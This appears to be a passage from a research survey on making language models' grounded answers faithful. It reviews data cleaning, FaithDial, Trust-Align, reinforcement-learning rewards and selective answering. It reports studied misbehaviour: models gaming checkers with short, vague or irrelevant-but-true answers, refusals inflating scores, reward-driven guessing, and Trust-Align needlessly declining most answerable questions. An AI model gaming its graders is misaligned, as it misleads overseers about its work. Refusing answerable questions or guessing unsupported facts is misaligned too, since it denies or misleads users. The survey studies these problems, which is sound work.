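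### Unsupported replies in conversation

In Wizard of Wikipedia, one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", replies using a passage from Wikipedia, usually a single sentence. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists examine 200 of the wizards' replies, who judged 62.0% of them unsupported by the passage, 19.7% wholly and 42.3% partly.

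Dziri, Milton and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on this dataset and two similar ones, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. The models were GPT-2, a general language model; DoHA, which has a separate attention mechanism for the source; and CTRL, which uses control tokens that favour faithful replies. The table shows the percentage of replies with unsupported content.

| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
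|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 clearly produced more unsupported content than people did, which Dziri, Milton and colleagues call amplification. DoHA's increase on Wizard of Wikipedia is small enough to be due to chance. CTRL produced much less unsupported content than people did on that dataset, but 42% of its replies were faithful without fitting the conversation, often because they copied the passage.

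The results don't show what caused the amplification. Every model learned from mismatched replies, so the study doesn't show how the same models would have behaved if trained on faithful ones. The comparison also used human replies from the training conversations but model replies from the test conversations. Dziri, Milton and colleagues suggest several possible causes besides the data, including pre-training and the method for selecting each word of a reply, and leave them to later work.

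Their models sampled from a narrow set of probable next words, which could plausibly explain some of it. If most replies to a certain kind of remark are unsupported, such a model will produce unsupported replies even more often than they occur in the data. When faulty references are a minority, as they were in Gigaword, the same tendency could make a model's outputs faulty less often than its data, but differences between the datasets and models make this hard to confirm.

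The kind of unsupported content matters too. About half of the hallucinated replies that people wrote in Wizard of Wikipedia expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. A reply such as "I absolutely love to surf" goes beyond the source passage, but that is a different fault from inventing a date.

### Rewriting the replies

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, made the comparison that the earlier dialogue study lacked. They paid crowd workers to rewrite 21,447 of the wizards' replies, or 85% of those in the selected conversations. The workers removed unsupported claims, restated information from the passage in their own words and, where the passage lacked an answer, had the wizard say that it didn't know. For example, they replaced the reply about loving to surf with one in which the wizard says that it is a bot and can't surf, then explains what surfers do. In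 a check of 500 rewritten replies, 94.4% were faithful.

They fine-tuned T5, a pre-trained Google model, on either the old or the new replies. Three people then judged each of 200 replies from each version.

| Training | Replies with unsupported content |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 55.8% |
| Original replies, with loss truncation | 42.5% |
| Rewritten replies | 23.2% |
| Rewritten replies, with loss truncation | 24.2% |
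| Original replies, then rewritten ones | 20.9% |

Rewriting the data cut unsupported content by more than half, even though the new dataset was only about a third as large. The benefit extended to conversations from another dataset, TopicalChat, where T5 produced unsupported content in 41.0% of its replies after training on the rewritten data, compared with 71.4% after training on TopicalChat itself. This is strong evidence that mismatched references cause hallucination in a model of this kind, though part of the drop probably came from teaching it not to claim personal experiences.

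Training on the original replies first did no visible harm if the rewritten ones came afterwards. A model may therefore be able to learn general conversational skills from mismatched data and unlearn the unwanted behavior later. Cleaning had only a small effect in Flores and Cohan's XSum experiment, which suggests that this doesn't always work.

The model trained on the rewritten replies still produced unsupported content in 23.2% of its own replies, although only 5.6% of the rewritten replies were unfaithful. Imitating those unfaithful replies can't account for a rate four times as high, so the model must also have misread passages or added details because of patterns learned in pre-training. An automatic classifier found unsupported content in only 4.3% of this model's replies, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

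Models trained on the dataset also learned to admit ignorance. In a test of 200 questions that the passage could not answer, people judged 83.2% of replies appropriate for a model trained on the rewritten data, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the original data. The two models used different training methods, so the data may not explain the whole gap. The rewritten data also contained many admissions of ignorance, so the result doesn't show that removing unsupported claims alone would have the same effect.

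### Larger models and longer texts

More recently, *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied letters that doctors write to patients leaving hospital. The letters averaged 113 words, about as long as ELI5's answers, and their source was the doctor's notes on the hospital stay. Two advanced medical students found 286 unsupported or incorrect statements in 100 letters. Many were probably not mistakes, since doctors know things that the notes leave out.

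The team removed or replaced these statements, then fine-tuned one copy of the open model Llama 2 70B on the 100 original letters and another on the corrected versions. The model trained on the original letters produced 2.60 hallucinations per letter, close to the doctors' 2.86. In one letter, it told a patient to increase a diabetes drug to a dose that was not in the notes. The model trained on the corrected letters produced 1.55 hallucinations per letter and left out no more key facts than the other model.

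They also gave GPT-4 five example letters in its prompt, without fine-tuning it. It produced 0.70 hallucinations per letter with original examples, 0.40 with corrected ones and 0.45 with none. These averages represent 14, 8 and 9 hallucinations, too few to rank the three prompts. Even the difference for Llama could be chance, since its averages also come from only 20 letters per model. With or without examples, GPT-4 hallucinated much less than Llama did after training on corrected letters. For a developer with access to a stronger model, using it may matter more than cleaning a small dataset.

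The results with Llama and with basketball reports suggest that better-matched references can help with texts of a hundred words or more. They don't show whether the improvement would last through the much larger training runs developers use now. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the 2025 study of models that write from memory, found that training on true text could make those models less accurate. A source that contains every fact should reduce that risk, but none of the cleaning experiments sorted references by whether the model had already learned their facts.

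Summaries also differ from answers in what a model can leave out. A headline can omit the location of an event, and a game report can omit an injury. But if someone asks where an attack took place and the documents don't include the location, the model has to answer from memory, guess or decline. Of these experiments, only the one with rewritten dialogue trained models to respond that the source lacked an answer.

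## Repairing the training data and teaching models to decline

Most of the cleaning experiments on summaries and dialogue changed the reference texts. Someone repairing a question-answering dataset can also change the documents or the question, or train the model to decline when the documents do not support an answer.

### Six repairs of one example

In the jellyfish example from ELI5, the Reddit answer includes details about lifespan and water content that are not in the web pages, which cover nerves. Each repair would change the example differently.

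| Repair | What the model would train on |
|---|---|
| Drop the example | Nothing |
| Find better documents | The same question and answer, with a page that gives lifespan and water content |
| Cut unsupported sentences | The same question and pages, with an answer that stops after the nervous system |
| Rewrite the answer from the documents | A new answer about how nerve cells help jellyfish orient themselves and sense light and touch |
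| Replace the answer with a refusal | The same question and pages, with "I couldn't find an answer in these documents" |
| Write a new question | The same answer and pages, with a question that also asks about lifespan and body composition |

Dropping the example also removes its sentences about brains, which the pages support. At least 30% of ELI5's examples are mismatched, so a strict filter would shrink the dataset considerably, and the remaining data would still contain no examples of declining to answer.

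A developer could find better documents by searching with the reference answer instead of the question. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* to prepare data for a different kind of training. They enter an existing answer into Google, keep up to ten pages and discard the example if they find fewer than three. They use the pages to check new answers, so their work doesn't show what a model would learn from reading the pages. In real use, the system can search only with the question, so a model trained on unusually good pages might trust poor ones too readily, as Yoran and colleagues' models did after training only on top search results.

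Cutting only the unsupported sentences keeps more of the data than discarding whole answers. It seemed to help with the letters to hospital patients, but medical students had to read every letter. An automatic detector would take less human work but would also cut many supported sentences.

Replacing the answer in the jellyfish example with a refusal would be wrong, because the pages contain a reasonable answer. A refusal suits the 8% of ELI5 documents in which Fan and colleagues found nothing relevant. The 27% with incomplete information need a partial answer, which takes more work to write.

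### Collecting the evidence first

Developers can avoid much of the mismatch by having people gather evidence before they write. For WebGPT (2021), OpenAI had people search the web, save quotations and then write answers, mostly to ELI5 questions. OpenAI trained a model to imitate them, then trained the model further on people's preferences between answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a source, so readers can check it.

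Chen, Xu and colleagues' check of answers written with the evidence at hand suggested that writers may still add unsupported claims. CLAPnq (2024), a dataset from IBM researchers, reduces this risk by having annotators answer each Google search question from a single Wikipedia passage. It also includes questions whose passage lacks the answer, so it provides both supported answers and cases where a model should decline. However, it has only about 5,000 questions, compared with ELI5's 272,000. The questions also differ, since often no single passage answers a "why" question on Reddit.

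### How Trust-Align rebuilds the examples

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, combined several repairs in a method called Trust-Align. They started with questions from ELI5, ASQA and QAMPARI, a dataset whose answers are lists of names. They grouped similar questions and had a language model score each group by how hard it would be to answer without extra information. They then selected about 10,000 questions, mostly from the harder groups, including 4,000 from ELI5.

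They retrieved 100 passages for each question, using a filtered web crawl for ELI5 and Wikipedia for the others. They split each ELI5 reference answer into three claims and used an entailment model to find which passages supported each claim. They then picked five passages that covered the claims as well as all 100 did.

Next they varied the passages. Some versions of a question came with passages that supported all the claims, some with passages that supported only a few, and some with similar-looking passages that supported none. This produced about 70,000 pairs of questions and passage sets.

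GPT-4 wrote a preferred answer for each pair, using only the claims that the passages supported, and the researchers' program added citations. If the passages supported none of the claims, the preferred answer was a refusal. Suppose the three claims are that jellyfish have no brain, have short lives and are mostly water. If the passages were about nerves, the preferred answer would say only that jellyfish have no brain. If the passages were about jellyfish stings, it would be a refusal.

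The method also needs bad answers, so Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets and had it answer all the pairs. About 41,000 of its answers had at least one fault. In 13,067 cases it answered when it should have declined, and in 8,786 it declined when it should have answered. The researchers kept roughly the worst half, which gave them 19,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

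They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. With r⁺ for the preferred answer, r⁻ for the rejected one, p for the model in training and p₀ for a frozen copy from before this training, each example contributes

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(r⁺)/p₀(r⁺)) − log(p(r⁻)/p₀(r⁻)) ] )

All the probabilities are conditional on the question and passages. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the preference. At the start of training both ratios equal 1, so the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Unlike imitation, which only raises the probability of a reference answer, this loss also penalizes a specific unsupported answer.

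### Fewer unsupported answers, many needless refusals

The ELI5 test has 1,000 questions, each with the top five search results. Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the passages support at least one of the three claims in its reference answer, and 207 questions meet this standard. They report how often each system answered and a score that averages its performance on answering and declining. The counts in the table can be calculated from these two numbers.

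| System | Answerable questions it declined (of 207) | Unanswerable questions it answered (of 793) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two worked examples in the prompt | 207 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with FRONT, a method for citing sources | 0 | 788 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to imitate the preferred answers | 106 | 135 |
| Llama 3 8B, full Trust-Align | 134 | 82 |
| GPT-4, told to decline if the passages lack the answer | 23 | 431 |

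Trust-Align taught the model to distinguish questions it could answer from the documents from those it couldn't, which neither the prompt nor FRONT did. But the model still declined 65% of the questions it could have answered. By the same calculation, it needlessly declined 194 of 610 questions on ASQA, or 32%. On ELI5, training on preferences led to 53 fewer unwarranted answers than training by imitation, but 28 more needless refusals.

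A model that declined every ELI5 question would make 207 mistakes, slightly fewer than Trust-Align's 216, because few questions are answerable. Whether Trust-Align is better than GPT-4 on ELI5 depends on how much worse an unsupported answer is than no answer.

The labels may explain some of the refusals. Trust-Align would label a question unanswerable if the passages answered it well but supported none of the points in the Reddit reply. Its training data therefore probably include refusals for such questions. Some of the 431 "unanswerable" questions that GPT-4 answered may also have had good answers in the passages.

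Breaking answers into three claims also loses content. Song and colleagues give the example of a Reddit answer explaining that burn blisters protect the skin underneath and that people shouldn't pop them, but the claims drawn from it include neither point. They suspect that such losses help explain why GPT-4 still had a higher overall score on ELI5.

As an alternative, the researchers had GPT-4 produce the preferred and rejected answers by repeatedly finding and correcting errors. On ELI5, a Llama 2 7B model trained on those answers scored 40.6 on their combined measure of answers, refusals and citations, compared with 44.8 for Trust-Align. Building an answer from checked claims may therefore work better than asking a model to correct an existing answer.

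Another experiment removed all the unanswerable questions from the training data, so every remaining preferred answer came from its passages. The resulting models answered all 948 ASQA test questions, including the 338 whose passages lacked the answer. When the training data included refusals, Llama 3 8B answered 56% of the test questions.

This comes close to the comparison missing from Joren and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, and it suggests that good documents alone don't teach a model to decline. But it isn't a clean test, because the rejected answers probably included needless refusals, which would have trained the models against declining.

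In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) later used Song and colleagues' tests to evaluate a method that chooses citations from the model's own predictions as it writes.

### Writing the question last

Hwang and colleagues built NewsQs in the opposite order, starting with news summaries and generating a question for each. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a small language model, on question-and-answer pairs from a sample of 1,200 taken from FAQ-style news articles. They also gave the model up to three names or similar terms from each summary to encourage questions that covered the whole text. Annotators judged an average of 96% of a summary's sentences relevant to its question when the model was given these terms, compared with 86% when it wasn't.

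Generating the question from the answer makes the two match. Given the whole jellyfish reply, a good question generator would also ask about lifespan and water, so the sentences on those topics would no longer be digressions. But the web pages would still lack the figures, and the model would still have to state them without a source. Hwang and colleagues' filter would not catch this problem, and they do not report training a question-answering model on the resulting data.

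Generating a question from the source text avoids that gap. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* used 2,000 web texts of 32,000 to 80,000 characters. For each text, a language model wrote a question that the text could fully answer. The model in training then answered the question, and another model checked that answer against the text, so nobody had to write a reference answer.

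### Rewarding the model's own answers

With reinforcement learning, the model doesn't have to imitate someone who knows more than it does. It never has to reproduce a Reddit user's figure for how much water is in a jellyfish, and if it invents a figure that the checker rejects, training makes that answer less likely.

One widely used algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others for the same question:

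advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question about jellyfish, and two get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the good answers an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore works best when the model already produces a good answer, or a refusal, some of the time.

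In *Enhancing Reliability*, a long answer scores 1 if the checker finds every claim supported and 0 otherwise, before small penalties. The table shows the results on FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers from supplied documents. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share supported.

| Model | Fully supported answers | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
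| MiMo-7B, before | 35.0% | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| MiMo-7B, after | 79.4% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 79.4% | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The share of fully supported answers rose sharply, but the answers lost about half of their supported content. The same language model supplied the rewards and graded this test, so the models may partly have learned what that checker accepts.

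Rewarding an answer only when every claim passes favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of passing, an answer with eight claims earns the reward 43% of the time and one with four claims 66% of the time. The recipe subtracts 0.2 from the reward of a bare answer, but the short answer in this example still has a slightly higher average reward, 0.46 compared with 0.43. If each claim had a 95% chance of passing, the longer answer would score higher.

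The researchers also tried rewarding the number of claims directly. The answers became longer, but accuracy fell to the lowest of any method they compared.

### Checking for contradictions instead of support

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward that is 1 unless a checker finds a contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages. The pages don't have to support the answer. "Jellyfish are half water" would fail if a page gave the right figure, but an invented lifespan would pass if no retrieved page mentioned lifespan. Only the checker sees the pages, so the models answer from memory. The method is therefore better suited to reducing false statements than to teaching models to rely on documents.

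With this reward, the average share of Qwen3-8B's claims that were false fell from 61.9% to 37.5% across two tests of long answers. On biographies, the number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. These models cut mostly false claims. The models in *Enhancing Reliability* were given documents and already made mostly supported claims, so they lost more supported claims when their answers got shorter.

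For comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each question and fine-tuned it to imitate the most accurate one instead of a human reference. This lowered the share of false claims only to 60.9%. Even the best of eight answers can contain errors, and imitation makes those errors more likely too.

They also tested a graded reward based on the share of claims that the pages supported. It reduced false claims nearly as much as the all-or-nothing reward, to 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward lowered that score only to 53.9. The model trained on the graded reward had learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to stay vague.

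The all-or-nothing reward has a loophole too, because a very short answer rarely contradicts anything. To limit this, Chen, Asai and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's probabilities move away from those it had before training. When they set the penalty too low, the answers became short and uninformative.

### Rewards that discourage or encourage declining

Reinforcement learning can also make models worse at declining. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal, so guessing could only help. After training, all four models declined less often than before on three sets of unanswerable questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B declined 1% of each set.

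To restore refusals, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. In a manual check of a sample, 87% of its changes worked. The researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with these unsolvable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining them. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | Word problems: without / with | Factual questions: without / with |
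|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% |

The improvement on factual questions is notable because the training contained only mathematics. But these questions, such as where all aliens live, have no answer at all. Recognising such a question is different from noticing that a web page lacks a particular fact.

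Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by a few points, and by up to ten on a set of 40 competition problems. The scores count a needless refusal as a wrong answer, so they don't show how much of the loss came from declining too often.

The smallest model's failure has a plausible explanation in the reward. If u is the chance that a problem is unsolvable and p the chance of solving it otherwise, declining earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p. Declining is better only if

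u > p / (1 + p)

A model that can't recognise unsolvable problems has to treat every problem as having a 10% chance of being unsolvable. Declining then earns more reward on average than answering only if the model would solve fewer than 11% of the solvable problems. The smallest model solved 70 to 80% of the problems in two easier tests, so declining was unlikely to increase its reward unless it could detect the missing information. It may also have declined too rarely during training for the reward to reinforce the behaviour.

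The amount that a refusal earns on an answerable question differs widely between studies.

| Study | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal | When the reward alone favours declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| *Enhancing Reliability*, short questions | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | When the chance of being right is below 10% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | Whenever an error is possible |

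On the last row, only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the trained model from declining everything. This worked reasonably well on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of them. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was unchanged, so the model had not forgotten the facts.

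Refusals learned in this way can depend on the prompt. In one experiment in *Enhancing Reliability*, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of every test prompt, the model failed on all the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model.

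Refusals can also inflate scores on long answers. *Enhancing Reliability* counts a reply with no claims as fully correct. On a set of biographies, Qwen3-4B's share of fully correct replies rose from 5% to 44%, but the model also learned to decline about 30% of the questions, so much of the gain may have come from refusals.

### Deciding whether to answer at the time of the question

Joren and colleagues found that adding documents can by itself make models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Their selective method leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses a separate program to decide whether to show the answer.

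Leading models often answer questions correctly even when the documents are insufficient, so withholding every such answer would discard correct ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combine a sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. To estimate confidence for open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model several times whether an answer is right. So many queries would cost too much for commercial models, so they ask those models for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

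The label comes from FLAMe, the smaller rating model in the earlier comparison. FLAMe reads the documents in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels them sufficient if any one chunk is. This saves computing time but could miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns the two signals into an estimate of the risk. With c for confidence and s equal to 1 if the documents are sufficient and 0 if not,

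P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s)))

The weights come from questions with known answers. The developer then chooses a threshold and withholds any answer whose estimated risk is above it. A medical service could set a low threshold and answer fewer questions than a service with less at stake.

On HotPotQA, adding the sufficiency label to the confidence score raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than five points when it answered about 70% of the set. Gemma 27B, an open Google model, gained over ten points when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On MuSiQue, the label did not help Gemma, and the label's weight in the regression was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and most of the errors that the program could predict were already identifiable from Gemma's confidence alone.

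The method can't correct a wrong answer, and it needs labelled questions to set the weights. Joren and colleagues tested it only on short answers. A paragraph may contain five sound sentences and one invented number, and a single decision to show or withhold the whole paragraph would either include the invented number or lose the sound sentences.

GopherCite's developers tried selective answering on ELI5. People judged 67% of the model's answers to be good and well supported when it answered every question, and 80% when it skipped the third of questions whose answers had the lowest learned scores. The score rates each answer as a whole and doesn't separately measure whether the documents are sufficient.

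### The methods compared

No study has tested all of these methods on the same model and questions, so the table compares what each one changes and requires, not how well it performs.

| Method | What it fixes | What it loses | Tested on long answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop mismatched examples | Removes unsupported targets | Good sentences in the same examples | Only on summaries and similar texts |
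| Find better documents | Gives the answer a source | Examples for which the search fails | No |
| Cut unsupported sentences | Removes claims without a source | Detail, and supported sentences cut by mistake | On patient letters |
| Collect evidence before writing | Ties the answer to its sources from the start | Scale, because people must do the research | Yes, but without a matched comparison |
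| Trust-Align | Supplies supported answers and refusals | Answers to many answerable questions | Yes, on ELI5 |
| Write the question from the answer | Makes the question fit the answer | Questions that people really asked | Long answers, but no trained model |
| Reward supported answers | Removes the reference answer altogether | About half of the supported claims in one test | Yes |
| Reward answers without contradictions | Reduces false statements | Some correct short answers | Yes, from memory |
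| Add unanswerable problems to reinforcement learning | Restores refusals | A few points of accuracy | No |
| Selective answering | Withholds risky answers without retraining | Some correct answers, and extra computing time | A related method, on ELI5 |
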